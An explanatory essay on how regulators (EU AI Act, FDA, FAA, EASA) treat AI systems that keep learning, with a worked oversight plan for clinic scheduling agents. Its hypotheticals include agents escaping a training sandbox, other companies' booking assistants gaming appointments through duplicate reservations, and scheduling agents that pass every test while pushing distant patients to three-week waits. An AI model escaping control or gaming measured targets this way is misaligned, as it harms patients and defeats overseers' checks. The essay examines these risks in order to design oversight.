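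*Chapter III*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the Act's rules on high-risk systems as adopted in 2024, includes two provisions on systems that keep learning. The first, Article 15(4), covers biased outputs that influence a system's later inputs. Providers must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain. If the ranking system puts older applicants near the bottom, recruiters will rarely interview them, and next week's training data will include few older applicants who got the job. The provider could counter this by placing a few applicants at random positions in the ranking and giving their results extra weight in training.

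Article 15(4) doesn't set a numerical limit on feedback. Its rule on learning systems covers only a system's own outputs. Other companies' agents are covered by a more general sentence in the same article, which requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems.

The second provision is Article 43(4), which requires a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

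The provider of the ranking system could therefore describe in its documentation the weekly retraining on the same kinds of data and the tests that each version must pass. It would then not need a new assessment every week. It would need one if it later added video interviews, which the documentation did not cover, and these affected the system's accuracy.

The answer is less clear if the provider planned the retraining but not its result. Suppose the system strongly prefers applicants from three universities after 30 weeks. The exception covers predetermined changes to the system "and its performance", which suggests describing the training method isn't enough. The safer course is to state in advance how much each important measure may change, and to treat the system as new if any measure goes outside its range.

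For many high-risk uses, including recruitment, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The same company therefore writes and approves the list of permitted changes, and outside authorities usually examine the system only after it is on sale.

Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system throughout its life by collecting and analysing performance data under a written plan. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. Recital 155 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) describes this monitoring as key to dealing promptly with risks from systems that continue to learn.

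The high-risk requirements don't apply yet. The Act set dates of August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The December 2027 date is for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and the August 2028 date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. Until the standards arrive, providers have little official guidance on what "as far as possible" means.

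### US medical devices

The FDA already reviews *predetermined change plans*, which describe the changes a manufacturer may later make to a device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan include a description of the changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the described changes without a new application for each.

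This August 2025 guidance replaced a version from December 2024. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), it includes a flowchart and six scenarios that show when a plan is enough and when a manufacturer has to apply again. The firm stresses that companies must implement the changes exactly as planned.

The guidance covers both automatic updates and those that need a person's decision, and the manufacturer has to state which it intends. An automatic update still has to pass the tests in the plan. If the FDA has authorised every step, software could retrain, test and release a model without human involvement. But a device that changed after every patient would be hard to fit into such a plan, because there would be no finished version to test before its next use.

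The FDA also recommends limiting a plan to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. For software that detects irregular heartbeats, a plan could allow retraining on recordings from a new brand of sensor, as long as the software still finds 95% of cases in a fixed test set. A plan to allow "learning from doctors' corrections" would be too vague, since nobody could predict what the software would learn from them. Many language-model agents learn in this open-ended way, so their operators would have to narrow what the agents may learn before writing a plan.

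A manufacturer can make the same change to every device or adapt each one to local conditions. Local adaptation requires much more testing. If ten hospitals each have their own version, the manufacturer must validate ten versions, perhaps with only a tenth of the data for each.

### Aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates *learned* AI from *learning* AI. Learned AI stays fixed in use. Its designer may retrain it on data from real flights, but each new version has to go through safety assurance, which limits how often it can be updated. Learning AI changes while it operates. The FAA accepts that it isn't possible to qualify every version of such a system, so the assurance has to cover the learning itself. The agency treats this as a research topic and suggests that new rules may be necessary, such as requirements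 for active monitoring or recurrent certification.

By this definition, Cursor's Composer is learned AI, because each version stays fixed until Cursor has tested the next. The shop's agent would be learning AI if it wrote notes to memory after each case, even if its weights never changed. Adding memory can therefore move an agent into the class for which the FAA has no established method.

A fixed safeguard could help in such cases. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US research report, assessed *run-time assurance*, in which a monitor checks a system during operation and hands control to a trusted backup if necessary. The report concluded that assurance and certification methods still need significant advances.

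The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that its current proposal doesn't permit continuous or online learning during operations "in certified environments". Developers would have to train the model offline and introduce updates through a documented change process, with monitoring to detect declining performance. The proposal, which dates from November 2025 (EASA, 2026), isn't binding yet, and a second proposal has to connect it to existing aviation rules.

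EASA also limits how much can depend on a learned component. Its 2024 guidance ranks components by how dangerous their failure would be, and at first EASA would accept no models trained on labelled examples in the two most critical levels. The guidance left reinforcement learning to a later edition, and a draft that EASA (2026) published for comment in June includes it. An agent can learn in a simulator and stay fixed in the air, so including reinforcement learning does not by itself permit learning in flight.

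Regulators in all three fields therefore allow an operator to collect data, retrain a model offline and test the result before releasing it. They differ on changes that take effect without such a test. EASA's proposal rules them out and the FAA has no method for them, while the EU's exception and the FDA's guidance could in principle allow some, if the provider can describe the changes and their effects in advance.

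### Safety cases for training runs

Training can cause harm before there is a product to certify. The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a system reaches the market, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. When OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face attack, it also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

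In September 2026 OpenAI proposed *safety cases* for training runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. For a training run, the argument would instead have to be that the run itself is acceptably safe.

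The main claim might be that agents in training won't affect outside systems without permission. The developer could support it with three smaller claims: the agents can reach only listed websites, staff will notice if an agent escapes, and staff can stop the training run within ten minutes. Each claim needs evidence, such as the results of testers' attempts to escape. A critic can then look for gaps. For example, an agent might upload a user's photograph to a listed website, so the developer also has to limit what agents can do on those sites.

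This approach suits agents that learn in use, because their training never finishes. It also requires the operator to write down its assumptions, so the operator can monitor them. The shop might argue that its refund process is safe as long as fewer than 20% of claims are false. If the share rises above 20%, the argument no longer holds, even if every version has passed its tests.

A safety case can also look convincing and be wrong. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) examined the loss of a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. He found that its safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was safe anyway. A good record is even weaker evidence of safety for a learning agent, because most of it comes from versions that are no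 longer in use.

### A sample plan for ten scheduling agents

Suppose a health group has ten clinics, and an agent at each one books, moves and cancels appointments. Each agent has its own policy and learns from how long patients wait and whether they turn up. Together the agents make 2,000 bookings a day and share two scanners. US law doesn't treat appointment software as a medical device, so the FDA wouldn't review this plan, but the group's board could. All the figures are invented.

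1. *Permitted changes.* Each week, the trainer may update the weights of two agents, using the last eight weeks of bookings. Agents may write notes about clinic routines. A note takes effect only after a nightly test and expires after 60 days.

2. *Changes that need new approval.* These are a new reward, tool, data source or underlying model, an eleventh agent, and any change to this plan.

3. *Expected effects.* The average wait, now 10 days, should stay between 8 and 12. Patients who rarely answer messages are most at risk, because an agent may learn to give their places to people who reply immediately.

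4. *Tests.* Each new version books 3,000 simulated urgent referrals alongside the current versions of the other nine agents. It fails if any patient waits more than 14 days without the agent alerting a person. In ordinary cases, the average wait may be at most half a day longer than with the reference version. For patients over 75 and patients who need an interpreter, it may be at most one day longer.

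5. *Fixed limits.* The booking software blocks any agent from cancelling an appointment less than 48 hours ahead, overbooking a session by more than 10%, or taking more than 20% of a scanner's day for one clinic.

6. *Stop conditions.* Learning stops at all ten clinics if a real urgent patient waits more than 14 days without an alert, if the average wait over a month is a day longer than with the reference version, or if outside software makes more than 20% of bookings (now 5%). The operations manager then restores earlier versions or has the clinics offer the first free appointment. Only the board can restart learning.

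7. *Reports.* The software logs every release and every rejected version. The manager tells the board about a stop within 24 hours and sends it a comparison with the reference version every month. The plan expires after 12 months.

If all 3,000 urgent tests succeed, the group can be 95% confident that the failure rate on such cases is below 1 in 1,000. Updating two agents a week means each one changes every five weeks. Updating the agents in turn should also reduce swings in demand for the scanners, as it did for the agents that shared a review team.

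For the monthly comparison, the reference version could handle a random 2% of bookings, or about 870 a month. If waits have a standard deviation of six days, the comparison would detect a half-day increase about four times in five and a full-day increase almost every time.

Suppose the agents at clinics 3 and 8 are due for an update in week seven. The new version for clinic 3 cuts the average wait by 0.4 days but adds 1.3 days for patients who need an interpreter, so it fails. The version for clinic 8 passes and goes live. The trainer shouldn't keep producing versions for clinic 3 until one passes, since a bad one may eventually pass by luck. After two similar failures, someone should examine the reward.

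### When another company's agents are involved

The first objection to certifying a process is that the approval covers only one company's agents, not the agents they interact with. Suppose patients start using another company's booking assistants, which learn from how soon they get an appointment. The assistants find that they get earlier appointments by reserving several and cancelling all but one. The clinics' agents see more cancellations and learn to overbook. Overbooked sessions run late, so the assistants reserve even more alternatives.

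Suppose that 10 extra duplicate reservations per 100 places lead the clinics' agents to overbook by 8, and that 8 overbooked places lead the assistants to make 12 duplicates. Each round trip multiplies the problem by

0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2

so it keeps growing. The clinics can measure their own reaction of 0.8, and the other company can measure its 1.5, but neither can tell from its own number that the loop is unstable. Both could have approved processes in which every version passes its tests against the other side's current behaviour.

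An outer limit helps even if the other company does nothing. Because the clinics' software caps overbooking at 10%, the duplicates level off at 15 per 100 places, although patients still get worse service than before. The stop condition on outside software also gives the clinics a reason to review tests they designed when such software was rare.

A certifier could go further and limit how strongly each company's agents may react to others. With two companies, if both reactions are below 1 in the same units, their product is also below 1 and the loop settles. With more companies, the reflexivity matrix gives a similar rule, which is that the sizes of each company's reactions to all the others must add up to less than 1. Each company could test this on its own by simulating changes in the others' behaviour. The booking assistants in the example would fail this test.

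This rule would be hard to apply to language-model agents, whose reactions may differ from one situation to the next. Somebody would also have to choose the units for the whole market, because a company could make its figure look smaller by using different ones. Agents can also settle on an outcome that is bad for patients, and none of the rules described above limits that harm.

Existing law divides responsibility by product. The FAA holds the designer and maintainer of an AI system accountable for it unless the law assigns responsibility to someone else. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. The same article requires a provider and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The clinics should have a similar contract with the supplier of their underlying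 model, because an unannounced update could change all ten agents at once.

The clinics and the booking company have no contract. Article 72 could require the provider of a high-risk system to analyse how it interacts with other systems, but doesn't give the provider a right to examine another company's agent. If a patient misses an urgent scan, each company can show that it followed its approved process. It is unclear who should have tested the two agents together, and who could order both to stop.

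### When every step is followed and the service gets worse

The second objection is that an operator can follow its process exactly while the agents' behaviour gets worse. Comparing each version with a fixed reference prevents small losses from adding up, but only in the things the operator measures.

Suppose the scheduling agents learn that patients who live far away often miss appointments, and start giving them the least popular times. These patients make up 5% of the total, and their average wait rises from 10 days to 20. Everyone else waits 0.6 days less. The overall average falls slightly, because

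0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 0.6 = −0.07

If older patients and those who need interpreters do no worse than before, every version passes.

One response is to make approval depend on evidence from outside the process. Each quarter, someone who doesn't run the agents could follow up 200 randomly chosen patients. About ten would live far away, and someone reading the results might well notice that they had all waited about three weeks.

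An outsider can also test the release gate by submitting several deliberately bad versions and checking whether any get through. This would have revealed the problem with distant patients only if the outsider had thought to test for it.

An expiry date also helps because it requires the operator to show every year, using new tests and current cases, that the agents still work well. Otherwise, learning continues until somebody proves harm. The FAA's suggestion of recurrent certification follows the same logic.

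These replies work best when harm becomes visible quickly. A delayed scan may lead to a late diagnosis that nobody discovers for a year, and by then each agent will have changed about ten times. There is also no general standard for how much worse an agent may get before its approval lapses. The AI Act gives no figure, and the FDA reviews the limits that each manufacturer proposes.
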